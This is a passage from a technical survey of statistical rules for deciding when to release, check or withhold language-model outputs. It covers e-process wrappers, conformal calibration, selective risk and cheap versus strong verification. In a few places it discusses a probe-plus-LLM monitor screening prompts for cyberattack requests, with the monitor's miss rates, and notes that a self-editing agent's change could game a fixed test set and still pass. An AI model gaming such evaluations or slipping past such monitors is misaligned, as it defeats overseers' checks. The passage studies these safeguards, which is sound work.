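The wrapper was compared with three simpler rules. The entropy rule releases when the model's average uncertainty about the next token is no higher than is typical for correct programs. The stability rule releases when two successive scores differ by at most one visible test and the latest score is at least 80%. The third rule applies a threshold of 0.20 to a single p-value. Only a perfect score gives a p-value that low, so this rule releases the first program that passes every visible test.

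| Rule | Releases on unsolved problems | Releases on solvable problems | Wrong among releases on solvable problems | Average release step, solvable problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77.0% | 0% | 6.3 |
| First perfect score | 6.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Stability | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Entropy | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% | 2.0 |

The wrapper clearly beats the entropy rule, which released about as often on problems the model couldn't solve as on those it could. Releasing the first output with a perfect score is a much stronger alternative. Over all 178 problems, it released 143 correct programs and six wrong ones, while the wrapper released 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. The wrapper therefore gave up 29 correct releases to avoid six wrong ones. Ignoring the extra sampling, that is worthwhile if a false release is more than about five times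 as bad as withholding a good output.

Thirty unsolved problems are too few to confirm the guarantee. A rule that released an output on 5% of unsolved problems would still have a 21% chance of releasing nothing on 30 of them. Zero releases in 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true release rate of up to 9.5%. To support a limit of 5% at the same confidence, the study would have needed at least 59 unsolved problems without a release. The system also produced a program with a perfect visible score on only two of the 30, so the study tested the wrapper on few of the failures it is meant to catch.

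The study also reveals little about systems that learn from feedback. On the solvable problems, 85% of first programs and 81% of tenth programs were correct, so later attempts were no better than the first and only added evidence. If revision did improve the output, low early scores would reduce the evidence before the good scores arrived.

The results depend on how finely the scorer can grade a program. With 20 visible tests instead of 30, the wrapper released on 65% of solvable problems at α = 0.10, and with ten tests it released on none. Fewer tests let more wrong programs tie with correct ones for the top score. A bolder betting function, with an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.7, raised the release rate on solvable problems to 82% but also released on one unsolved problem.

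### When no rule can help

A rule that always abstains satisfies the target perfectly. Cho and Sun therefore ask how often any rule with the same limit on false release could release on solvable tasks, and they prove that

P(release | solvable) ≤ P(release | unsolvable) + TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between solvable and unsolvable tasks in the probability of any event the rule can observe. Because a release depends only on what the rule observes, the probability of release can't differ between the two kinds of task by more than TV.

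If the scores of wrong outputs on unsolvable tasks are distributed exactly like those of correct outputs, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is zero. A rule that releases on at most 5% of unsolvable tasks then releases on at most 5% of solvable ones, however it combines the scores. To release on 77% of solvable tasks while releasing on at most 10% of unsolvable ones (α = 10%), TV has to be at least 0.67. A system that abstains too often may therefore need a better scorer, because a new stopping rule can't distinguish tasks that the scores don't distinguish.

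Even the best rule may fall far short of the limit. For a single verdict from the running example's verifier, TV is 0.6, the gap between its pass rates of 90% for acceptable outputs and 30% for unacceptable ones. With α at 1%, the limit on the release rate for acceptable outputs is 61%. But the best rule for a single verdict is to release one in 30 of the outputs that pass, chosen at random, and this releases only 3% of acceptable outputs.

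Cho and Sun also prove that the wrapper will probably release an output on a solvable task if correct outputs supply enough evidence on average. In the MBPP+ study, the average total was 11.23 on a logarithmic scale, just short of the required 11.32, so the theorem does not apply there, although the wrapper still released outputs for most of the solvable problems. The theorem is more useful for identifying what would help (more correct outputs, or a larger gap between their scores and those of the failures) than for predicting the release rate.

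### Other sources of validity

*E-valuator* (2025) estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled runs, which Cho and Sun avoid doing. It estimates how probable a whole sequence of scores is in successful runs and in unsuccessful ones, and corrects for errors in these estimates. If a program that has scored 29 out of 30 nine times is likely to do so again, a rule of this kind could give the tenth score almost no weight. The method needs enough labelled runs to estimate the probabilities of entire sequences, and future runs have to resemble the labelled ones.

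Stronger guarantees are possible when a system revises a program that will handle many tasks. Some agents rewrite their own prompts or code and keep a change if it raises their score on a small test set. After hundreds of changes, many apparent improvements are due to luck. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, tested this rule with small Qwen2.5 models in a setting where no substantial improvement was available, and it still accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run. PACE runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, counts only the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds, and accepts the change when an e-process reaches 1/α. In the same setting, it accepted almost no changes. Its error limit applies to each proposed change separately, so at α = 5% it could still accept an average of ten out of 200 useless changes.

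*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error over all rounds together. Its method, BranchCert, compares a batch of edited programs with the current one on a fixed set of tasks, taken in random order. It stops when it can name an edit that meets the required improvement or conclude that none does. A version that also used scores from earlier rounds was tested on six recorded runs in which a model rewrote its own prompt. It reached every verdict correctly, after reading 19.4% of the scores on average.

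BranchCert requires no assumptions about how the model produced the edits, because the tester shuffles the tasks. The tasks read so far are therefore a random sample of the full set, even if the model has learned from every earlier round. A system deciding whether to release one answer to one prompt has no set of tasks to shuffle, so Cho and Sun have to assume something about failures instead. BranchCert's guarantee covers only the scores on its fixed set of tasks, so an edit that games those tasks would pass.

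### Whether another revision will help

The wrapper decides when there is enough evidence to release, but it takes the next revision for granted. Revision can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, therefore base the stopping decision on the expected effect of one more repair. Let b be the probability that the current output is correct, r the chance that a repair fixes a wrong output, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. The expected change in the probability of being correct is

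(1 − b)r − bd

which is positive only when b is below r/(r + d). Suppose that repairs fix 40% of wrong outputs and damage 10% of correct ones. The boundary is then 0.8. An output that is 60% likely to be correct gains 10 percentage points from a repair, while one that is 90% likely to be correct loses 5.

The rule, VRR-Stop, estimates b from eight verifier votes per round and r and d from up to 300 labelled repairs. The boundary ranged from 0.95 in a favourable setting to 0.29 in one where Wu and colleagues deliberately used an unsuitable repair prompt. An output that is 80% likely to be correct should therefore go back for repair in the first setting and be released in the second.

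With the unsuitable prompt, five forced rounds of repair cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 70.0% to 11.6%. VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs. Almost all of its advantage over forced repair came from leaving answers alone, and its lead over making no repairs was within the margin of error. In the setting where repair was useful, five forced rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while VRR-Stop reached 84.5%.

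In 55% of the runs with the unsuitable prompt, a repair turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The verifier accepted 24% of these wrong answers by majority vote, so a loop that repairs until an answer passes will release them.

VRR-Stop also needs a verifier that can distinguish correct from incorrect answers. With a Llama model whose acceptance rates for the two differed by only 3 percentage points, VRR-Stop estimated b incorrectly and kept repairing, and accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% for no repairs. With the same model, a cruder rule that kept the original answer unless a revision received at least five more of the eight votes scored 79.3%.

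Coding agents show a milder version of the same problem. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models and checked the intermediate versions of each bug fix with hidden tests. When the agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs. But further work often left the fix unchanged. In one widely used setup, Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands after its first pass. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80% of the runs the model then submitted the fix it already had.

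Stopping at the first pass saved 24–31% of the cost for this model and reduced the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a repeat experiment, waiting until the same fix had passed twice saved 23% and reduced the share solved by 1.0 point, although the true loss could be more than 2 points. A second pass on unchanged code adds little evidence that the code is correct. Waiting for it probably helps because it shows that the agent has stopped changing the code, so stopping then misses less improvement.

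The loss from stopping early depends on what the system would have done next. In a second setup, the same model later changed its fix in 40% of the runs that the two-pass rule would have stopped, compared with 10% in the first. The rule lowered the share of solved tasks by 2.8 points in the second setup and 0.3 in the first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more fixes than they repaired, so stopping early raised the share of solved tasks by 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to choose the number of passes while keeping the loss within 2%. The の result was four passes, and stopping that late saved little.

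## Thresholds calibrated on past outputs and on a live stream

Yang and colleagues chose how many passes to wait for by trying each number on recorded runs. Other stopping rules can use past cases similarly. If people have labelled past outputs as acceptable or not, a system can pick the threshold that would have worked on those outputs, without modelling how the scores are distributed. The threshold also has to work on new prompts, which conformal prediction can guarantee.

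### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Suppose a system has recorded how many samples the model needed to produce an acceptable output for each of 99 past prompts. It sorts these counts from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 7. If the system draws 7 samples for a new prompt, at least one will be acceptable with probability at least 90%.

If nothing distinguishes the new prompt from the 99 old ones, its count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the counts are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is at most 7. With n past cases and a tolerated failure rate of ε, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value. The counts can follow any distribution.

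The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 prompts is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Prompts are no longer exchangeable if users start asking harder questions after the calibration, or if each prompt is a follow-up to the last. A model update also breaks the guarantee, because the old counts came from a different model.

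The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with a 10% limit, a calibration set of 500 past cases has a 48% chance of giving a threshold that fails more than 10% of the time. The excess is usually only one or two percentage points, but the user can't tell whether their calibration set has this problem.

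### A stopping rule for sets of outputs

Standard conformal prediction checks every possible answer and returns all those that look plausible enough. That is impossible for text, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated the sampling procedure instead. Their method builds a set of outputs for each prompt:

1. Draw a sample.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is too low, or if it is too similar to an output already in the set.
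3. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if confidence in the set is high enough. If not, go back to step 1, up to a limit of 20 samples.

The quality estimate is the probability the model gave to the text, adjusted for length. One simple measure of confidence in the set is the quality of its best member.

The thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping have to be calibrated together. For each combination, Quach and colleagues count the past prompts for which the final set contains no acceptable output, and test the hypothesis that the true failure rate exceeds ε. Suppose ε is 10% and there are 200 past prompts. If a combination fails on 10 of them, the p-value is 0.8%, the chance of 10 or fewer failures when the true rate is 10%, which is low enough to accept the combination. With 15 failures the p-value is 14%, so the combination is not accepted even though its observed failure rate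 is 7.5%.

Testing many combinations raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. The method therefore uses some of the data to rank the combinations, then tests them in that order on the remaining data. From those that pass, it picks the one that best combines small sets with few wasted samples. If none passes, it returns no combination.

The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts will get a set containing an acceptable output. This is stronger than the guarantee of basic conformal prediction, which holds only on average over calibration sets, but it still requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

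Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, using quality to decide when to stop produced sets less than half as large as drawing a fixed number of samples did. The guarantee depends on the definition of "acceptable". A generated X-ray report was acceptable if a separate model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report.

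### SAFER

Some later methods assumed that the model would eventually produce an acceptable answer to every question, and they can exceed their error limits when it doesn't. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) reports a test of one such method, TRON, on trivia questions. The limit was 3%, but more than 6% of the answer sets from the model OpenChat-3.5 contained no correct answer.

The first of SAFER's two stages finds the smallest number of samples that keeps the failure rate below a limit α, using the same binomial calculation as before. With 200 past questions, a 10% limit and δ = 5%, this is the smallest number at which no more than 12 questions lack an acceptable answer. If even the maximum number of samples is not enough, SAFER abstains. That decision depends only on the calibration set, so it applies to every question at that risk level, including easy ones. Every question also gets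 the same number of samples, because SAFER chooses a fixed N in advance and does not adapt it to each prompt.

The second stage removes answers to which the model gave a low probability. SAFER sets this filter so that, among questions with an acceptable answer in the set, it removes all the acceptable ones at most a share β of the time. The overall failure rate is then at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

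With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limit is 14.5%. On the trivia questions, the five models tested had average failure rates between 12.5% and 13.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter reduced the average set size from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

### From a set to a single answer

A chatbot usually has to return one answer, and a guarantee that a set contains an acceptable answer does not guarantee that the returned answer is acceptable. Suppose 90% of sets contain five answers, exactly one of them acceptable, and the other 10% contain no acceptable answer. Picking an answer at random gives an acceptable one 18% of the time. A scorer that finds the acceptable answer in 70% of the sets that have one raises this to 63%. Of the 37% of cases that still fail, 10 percentage points come from sets with no acceptable answer and 27 come from errors by the scorer, which the calibration did not test.

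Adding outputs to a set makes it more likely to contain an acceptable one, but also more likely to contain a harmful one. If 1% of samples are harmful, independently of each other, a set of five contains at least one harmful output 4.9% of the time.

In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) calibrate a single answer instead. They score each claim in an answer by how likely it is to be true if the earlier claims are, and multiply these scores. The system samples only from answers whose product is above a calibrated threshold, and is more likely to abstain when few answers pass. If prompts are exchangeable, the average error is at most α, but this average counts abstentions as correct. If α is 5% and the system abstains half the time, up to 10% of the answers it gives can be wrong.

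### Marginal and selective risk

The 5% in that example is a limit on marginal risk, the share of all prompts that lead to a wrong release. The 10% is a limit on selective risk. The two can be much further apart:

| | Prompts | Released | Wrong releases | Marginal risk | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 1,000 | 900 | 45 | 4.5% | 5% |
| System B | 1,000 | 100 | 45 | 4.5% | 45% |

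Both systems meet a 5% limit on marginal risk, but almost half of System B's answers are wrong. A system can always reduce its marginal risk by answering less often, even if its answers get no better.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measures the gap between marginal and selective risk for A-RCPS, an earlier method that uses e-processes to limit marginal risk. On synthetic data with a 10% limit, marginal risk was 4.2% and selective risk was 14.7%. On medical exam questions, marginal risk was 12.8% and selective risk was 20.6%.

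### Certifying thresholds during use

Khosravi and Huo's main example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. Its contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check of dosages, contraindications and citations. The hospital can't rely on a calibration set from before the updates, and a cluster of failures in the first month is unacceptable even if the long-run average is good.

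Their method, Conformal Selective Acting (CSA), learns which thresholds are safe while the system is running. It starts with a list of candidate thresholds, 15 in the main tests, and keeps a separate e-process for each. Every prompt is one round:

1. The model answers, and a scorer rates how uncertain the answer is. In the main tests, the rating comes from how much five samples disagree.
2. The system releases the answer if the uncertainty is at or below the current threshold. Otherwise it abstains.
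3. The verifier checks the answer, whether or not the system released it.
4. For every candidate threshold that would have released the answer, the system multiplies the e-process by 1 + λα after a pass or by 1 − λ(1 − α) after a fail. The number λ is the size of the bet, which depends on earlier verdicts.
5. The system certifies any threshold whose e-process has reached a fixed level. In the next round it uses the most permissive certified threshold, or abstains if there is none.

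If a threshold's failure rate is α or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that the system ever certifies it. CSA divides the permitted error δ among the candidates, so with δ = 10% and 15 candidates, the e-process has to reach 150 to certify a threshold. The last step assumes that the failure rate rises with the threshold. Every threshold stricter than a certified one is then also safe but releases fewer answers, so the most permissive certified threshold is the best choice.

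Certification is slow when the limit is strict. After an unbroken run of passes, CSA's formula sets λ to α/(1 − α)². At a 20% limit, each pass adds 6.25% to the evidence, and certifying a threshold takes a little over 80 passes in a row. At the hospital's 5% limit, each pass adds 0.28%, and certification takes about 1,800 in a row. With the largest bet that CSA permits, 193 passes in a row would be enough, but each failure would halve the evidence. Labelled past cases can supply some of these verdicts before the system goes live.

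### The bound and its slack

CSA limits the selective risk of the actual stream, at every round simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, after N releases,

selective risk ≤ α + ν + c₁√(ℓ/N) + c₂ℓ/N, where ℓ = log(1/δ) + log log(eN + e)

Here ν is an allowance for changes in the model or prompts, and c₁ and c₂ are constants whose values are not given in the theorem. With δ = 10%, as in the main tests, the bound holds with probability at least 80%.

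The terms after α are slack, and are largest at the start. Even a simpler bound that applies only to a single look at a fixed N has a slack of 10.7 percentage points after 100 releases, 3.4 after 1,000 and 1.1 after 10,000. The hospital's limit after its first 100 answers would therefore be above 15%, not 5%. This is a serious weakness because the method is meant to prevent early clusters of failures.

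The bound also has three main conditions. The system must fix the model, the scorer and the threshold before it receives the round's verdict. The failure rate must not fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. A safe threshold must stay safe, apart from the drift covered by ν.

The last condition is the hardest to meet when the model keeps changing, because the basic version of CSA never withdraws a certificate. In one live test on mathematics problems, the estimated limit of the safe thresholds fell three times over seven model updates. A second version discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again. Each restart uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds, and restarts have to be frequent enough that little has changed by the next one.

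### Tests of Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo first ran CSA on 480 streams, combining eight question sets, six limits from 5% to 30%, and ten random orders. CSA never exceeded the limit, but it released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit. For each question set, the main comparison uses the lowest limit at which at least one competing offline method released anything. At those limits, CSA released 29% to 72% of answers. Each stream repeats the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so it is much less varied than a stream of the same length without repeats.

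In another 160 streams, the questions came in difficult orders, such as easy ones first and hard ones later. CSA again never violated the limit, while releasing everything violated it in all 160. In 9 of the 16 settings, however, CSA avoided violations by releasing nothing.

The most realistic test had 10,300 live rounds across five pairings of a model with a question set, and the model was trained further after every 100 questions. CSA had no violations and released between 52% and 91% of answers, but the limits on the failure rate were loose, from 15% to 40%. The 91% came from health licensing questions with a limit of 30%, where releasing every answer would have given a failure rate of 28.5%. CSA released nothing on the same questions at limits of 20% and 25%.

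The tests also exclude violations in the first 500 releases, when the guarantee is weakest. In the mathematics test, which allows for the slack as well, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in at least one repetition without counting as a violation, although the limit was 40%. The results are good evidence that CSA controls failures over a long run, but much weaker evidence that it does so from the beginning.

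### Why the verifier is not the gate

Khosravi and Huo's introduction describes the verifier's verdict as arriving before the release decision, but in their algorithm the system decides first and the verifier runs afterwards, so the verdict can affect only later rounds. If the verdict were available before the decision, the system could block every answer that failed and would not need thresholds or e-processes.

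CSA is therefore useful only when getting a verdict before every release would take too long or cost too much. In the benchmark tests, the verifier compares each answer with a known correct one, which a deployed system wouldn't have for a new question. In practice, the verdict might come from a person who reviews the answer the next day. The hospital example is less convincing, because a rule-based dosage check could probably run before release. The exact-match check in the tests took 59 microseconds, while generating an answer took about 17 seconds.

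If verdicts are hard to obtain, CSA can check a random fraction of rounds and give each verdict proportionally more weight. In a test on mathematics problems with a 40% limit on the failure rate, the first certificate came after an average of 70 rounds when CSA checked every round and 705 when it checked one in ten. The final failure rate stayed below the limit in both cases, but the share of streams with a violation along the way rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20 with the less frequent checks.

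The guarantee covers only failures that the verifier detects, however the verdicts arrive. If the hospital's check catches 70% of harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a detected failure rate of 5% means that 7.1% of released answers are harmful. An answer that gives the correct dose of a drug for the wrong illness might pass every rule, and CSA does not limit how often that happens. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect verifiers, such as AI judges with known error rates, as an open problem.

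### Recalibrating as labels accumulate

A system may also keep the same model while people continue to label its outputs. Recalculating the threshold whenever new labels arrive is another case of repeated looks at accumulating data. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if a system keeps recalibrating with the standard conformal correction, or with one designed for a single calibration size, the threshold's true failure rate will exceed the limit infinitely often.

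Hultberg and colleagues prevent this with a larger safety margin. The system chooses the least cautious threshold whose failure rate on the n labelled cases is at most α − γ, where the margin γ shrinks roughly as √(log log n / n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate is then at most α at every calibration size. No margin that shrinks faster gives this guarantee.

For α and δ both equal to 10%, their formulas give the following numbers of failures allowed among the labelled cases:

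| What the guarantee covers | 500 cases | 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over calibration sets | 49 | 999 |
| One calibration set, at one size | 32 | 932 |
| A growing calibration set, at every size | 26 | 884 |

Protecting against repeated recalibration requires little more than the second guarantee does, although with these settings the system needs at least 53 labelled cases before it gets a useful threshold.

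Unlike CSA's bound, this one has no slack above α, because the threshold already includes the margin. But it limits the expected failure rate on the next case, while CSA limits the share of failures among the answers released so far. If the loss is a wrong release, this expected rate is the marginal risk, averaged over all prompts. The labelled cases must also be independent draws from one distribution. New prompts may come from a different distribution only if the operator knows how much more or less likely each case has become, which is rarely possible for users' prompts. Hultberg and colleagues tested the method on regression and image classification but not on language models.

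## When a cheap score should trigger a costly check

With a calibrated threshold, a system can use a score to decide whether to release or withhold an output. Many systems can also delay the decision and get a better but more expensive check from a larger model, a full test suite or a human reviewer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls the cheap score weak verification and the better check strong verification, and works out which scores justify the cost of a strong check.

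### The two-threshold policy

Suppose that an output with a cheap score of w is acceptable with probability w. Let L again be the loss from releasing a harmful output and W the loss from withholding a good one, and let k be the price of a strong check that never errs. The system has three options, with these expected losses:

- release the output: (1 − w)L
- withhold it: wW
- check it and follow the verdict: k

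Compared with checking, releasing has a lower expected loss when w is above 1 − k/L, and withholding does when w is below k/W. Between these thresholds, checking has the lowest expected loss. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no policy based on the cheap score alone does better than this rule.

If the loss is 100 for releasing a harmful output, 2 for withholding a good one and 1 for running a strong check, the system should release at scores above 0.99, withhold below 0.5 and check in between. At a score of 0.98, the average loss is 2 for releasing, 1.96 for withholding and 1 for checking. Without the strong check, the system would withhold below about 0.98 and release above it. Most scores between 0.5 and 0.99 are therefore ones at which the check replaces withholding.

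In the running example, an output that passes the cheap verifier is acceptable with probability 99.66%, and one that fails is still acceptable with probability 93.4%. The system should therefore release the passes and check the fails:

| Policy for 10,000 outputs | Harmful outputs released | Good outputs withheld | Strong checks | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
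| Follow the cheap verifier | 30 | 990 | 0 | 4,980 |
| Release passes, check fails | 30 | 0 | 1,060 | 4,060 |
| Check everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The cheapest policy still releases 30 harmful outputs, because the strong check never sees them.

As the loss from harm, L, rises, the upper threshold moves towards 1. It is 0.9 when L is 10 and 0.999 when L is 1,000. Once L exceeds 298, a pass from the cheap verifier isn't enough to justify release, and the system should check every output. The lower threshold stays at 0.5 because it depends only on the cost of the check and the loss from withholding a good output. If that loss is smaller than the cost of a check, the system should never check.

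### A strong check that makes mistakes

Real strong checks also err. If the check passes a share f of harmful outputs and rejects a share g of good ones, the expected loss from checking rises to

k + (1 − w)fL + wgW

With W = 2, k = 1 and both error rates at 5%, the band of scores worth checking changes as follows:

| Loss from a harmful release | Band with a perfect check | Band with 5% errors |
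| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 to 0.999 | 0.983 to 0.9988 |

Now both thresholds rise with the cost of harm. A doubtful output is no longer worth checking when L is large, since the check might miss the harm, and withholding the output costs at most 2. In the running example, this reverses the policy. When L is 100, the system releases passes and checks fails, as before. When L is 1,000, it checks the passes and withholds the fails without a check. (The table assumes that the strong check and the cheap score have no blind spots in common.)

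In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) screened prompts, rather than outputs, for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe like Anthropic's scored each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the roughly 8% that scored between two thresholds. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

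Sending Flash more prompts than it received at the best setting increased the error. Flash was much more expensive than the probe but not consistently more accurate. Both missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, and Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Flash did better on ordinary traffic, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.7% for the probe.

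The value of a fallible check also depends on how common errors are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, concludes that checks by language models are useful only when bad citations are common or a person reviews the flagged ones. When bad citations are rare, a large share of the flags are false alarms.

### Calibrated scores and informative scores

The two thresholds are correct only if the cheap score is calibrated, but a calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose 90% of outputs are acceptable and a scorer gives every output 0.9. The score is perfectly calibrated, but in the example with costs of 100, 2 and 1, the system has to check every output, for an average loss of 1. Another calibrated scorer might give 0.995 to nine outputs in ten and 0.045 to the rest. The system then never needs the strong check, and its average loss falls to 0.46. Scores that are often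 close to 0 or 1 have a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

A score can also be informative without being well calibrated. In one of their tests, DeepSeek-Chat scored another model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. On the easiest of three difficulty levels, 92.2% of solutions were correct. Correct solutions scored 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.33, so the scores were useful for deciding what to check. But their average squared error was 0.089, higher than the 0.072 that would have resulted from giving every solution a score of 0.922. On the hardest level, correct solutions averaged 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, and many more scores left doubt about whether a solution was correct.

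### Learning the thresholds during use

Because calibration is hard to guarantee, Kiyani and colleagues also propose an algorithm that doesn't need it. Selective Strong Verification (SSV) takes two limits from the user: α, the share of wrong outputs that the system may release on the cheap score, and β, the share of correct outputs that it may reject on the cheap score. It adjusts both thresholds as it goes:

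1. If the score is between the thresholds, the system runs the strong check and follows its verdict.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system releases the output without a check, except that with a small probability q it runs the check anyway. It treats scores below the lower threshold the same way, but rejects instead of releasing.
3. If a check finds a wrong output that scored above the upper threshold, SSV raises that threshold by η(1 − α)/q, where η is a step size. If the wrong output came from between the thresholds, SSV lowers the upper threshold by ηα.
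4. Correct outputs move the lower threshold in a similar way.

With α = 5%, η = 0.01 and q = 10%, a wrong output found above the upper threshold raises that threshold by 0.095, and one found between the thresholds lowers it by 0.0005. The upward step is divided by q to make up for the wrong outputs that the system released without checking. The upward and downward steps balance when 5% of wrong outputs score above the upper threshold.

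The random checks are essential. Without them, a system whose threshold was too low could release almost everything and never discover its mistakes.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay close to α and β for any sequence of prompts, even one that depends on earlier verdicts. But the allowance for chance is large. With the settings above and 95% confidence, the limit on the error rate for wrong outputs is still 5% plus 10.7 percentage points after 10,000 wrong outputs, and if 1% of outputs are wrong, reaching that many takes about a million outputs. The theorem covers only a single look at a number of outputs fixed in advance, so it is not anytime-valid.

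Neither limit bounds selective risk. A system that releases 15% of wrong solutions and 85% of correct ones would have a selective risk of 1.5% on the easiest mathematics problems and 16% on the hardest, where only 47.9% of solutions are correct.

In the tests, the error rates settled much closer to their targets than the theorem requires. With both limits at 5% on the mathematics problems, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%, although the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between difficulty levels. The savings were clearest on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time:

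| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, both limits 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both limits 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the cheap score was less informative, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while the system that always checked reached 63.5% with 2.8. Both strong checks had access to the correct solution, so the tests don't show how SSV performs when the strong check is wrong.

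### When checking makes an answer worse

A checker that also revises outputs can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as the repairs in the VRR-Stop tests did. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) calls this a harmful flip and the reverse a helpful fix. In the paper's tests, a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered a question and then had to run at least two checks on its answer, such as substituting it back into the problem. It was to keep the answer if the checks passed and repair it otherwise.

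Their system, SEVRA, uses a classifier to predict whether this second step will produce a helpful fix, and skips it if a fix is unlikely. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Harmful flips, share of all problems | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt, up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | none | 4,313 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
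| Check selected answers (SEVRA) | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| First attempt, up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | none | 5,124 |

SEVRA checked 48% of the answers. It corrected wrong answers on 18.3% of problems, compared with 18.7% when the model checked every answer, and it changed correct answers to wrong ones less than half as often. The difference in accuracy between SEVRA and checking every answer could be due to chance.

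But allowing a longer first attempt did as well as SEVRA and used 28% fewer tokens. The shorter limit had cut off 45% of the first attempts, so most of what SEVRA detected was probably unfinished work. A simple classifier scored 75.9% using features such as the attempt's length and whether it had finished. This was almost as high as the score of the version that used a language model to read the attempt.

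On grade-school mathematics, where the first attempt was right 93.4% of the time, checking every answer made as many right answers wrong as it corrected. SEVRA checked only 3% of answers, made no right answers wrong and raised accuracy to 94.5%, but the longer first attempt reached the same accuracy. On common-sense questions, checking every answer reduced accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, because it changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right.

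The formula from VRR-Stop explains these differences. On the competition problems, checking fixed about 46% of wrong answers and damaged 3.7% of right ones, so it helped on average when an answer was less than about 92% likely to be right. On the common-sense questions, it fixed and damaged nearly equal shares of wrong and right answers, both just under 8%, so the threshold was close to 50%. Well over half of the first answers to those questions were right, so checking all of them was bound to lower accuracy.

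Flips matter even more when a wrong output can cause serious harm. If releasing a harmful output carries a loss of 100, a checker that turns 3.7% of good outputs into harmful ones adds an average loss of 3.7 for each good output it checks. Withholding that output would add a loss of only 2. A system can avoid these flips by letting the checker accept or reject an output but not edit it.

The timing of a check can matter more than the number of checks. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when the system checked their actions only as they were finishing, which meant checking 4% of all steps. When the system checked every fifth step, which came to 21% of all steps, the agents solved 75.0%.

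### Releasing an output without scoring it

Even a cheap score costs something, so a system might release an output without scoring it at all. In Weitzman's version of Pandora's problem, Pandora must open a box before she can take it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removes this requirement, so that Pandora can take a closed box and save the cost of opening it. For a language model, that means releasing an unscored output. (The match is exact if the outputs already exist and only scoring costs money.)

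Each box now needs a second number besides its reservation value. The backup value b is the value of the best alternative at which opening the box is just worth its cost k, compared with taking it unopened:

E[max(b − v, 0)] = k

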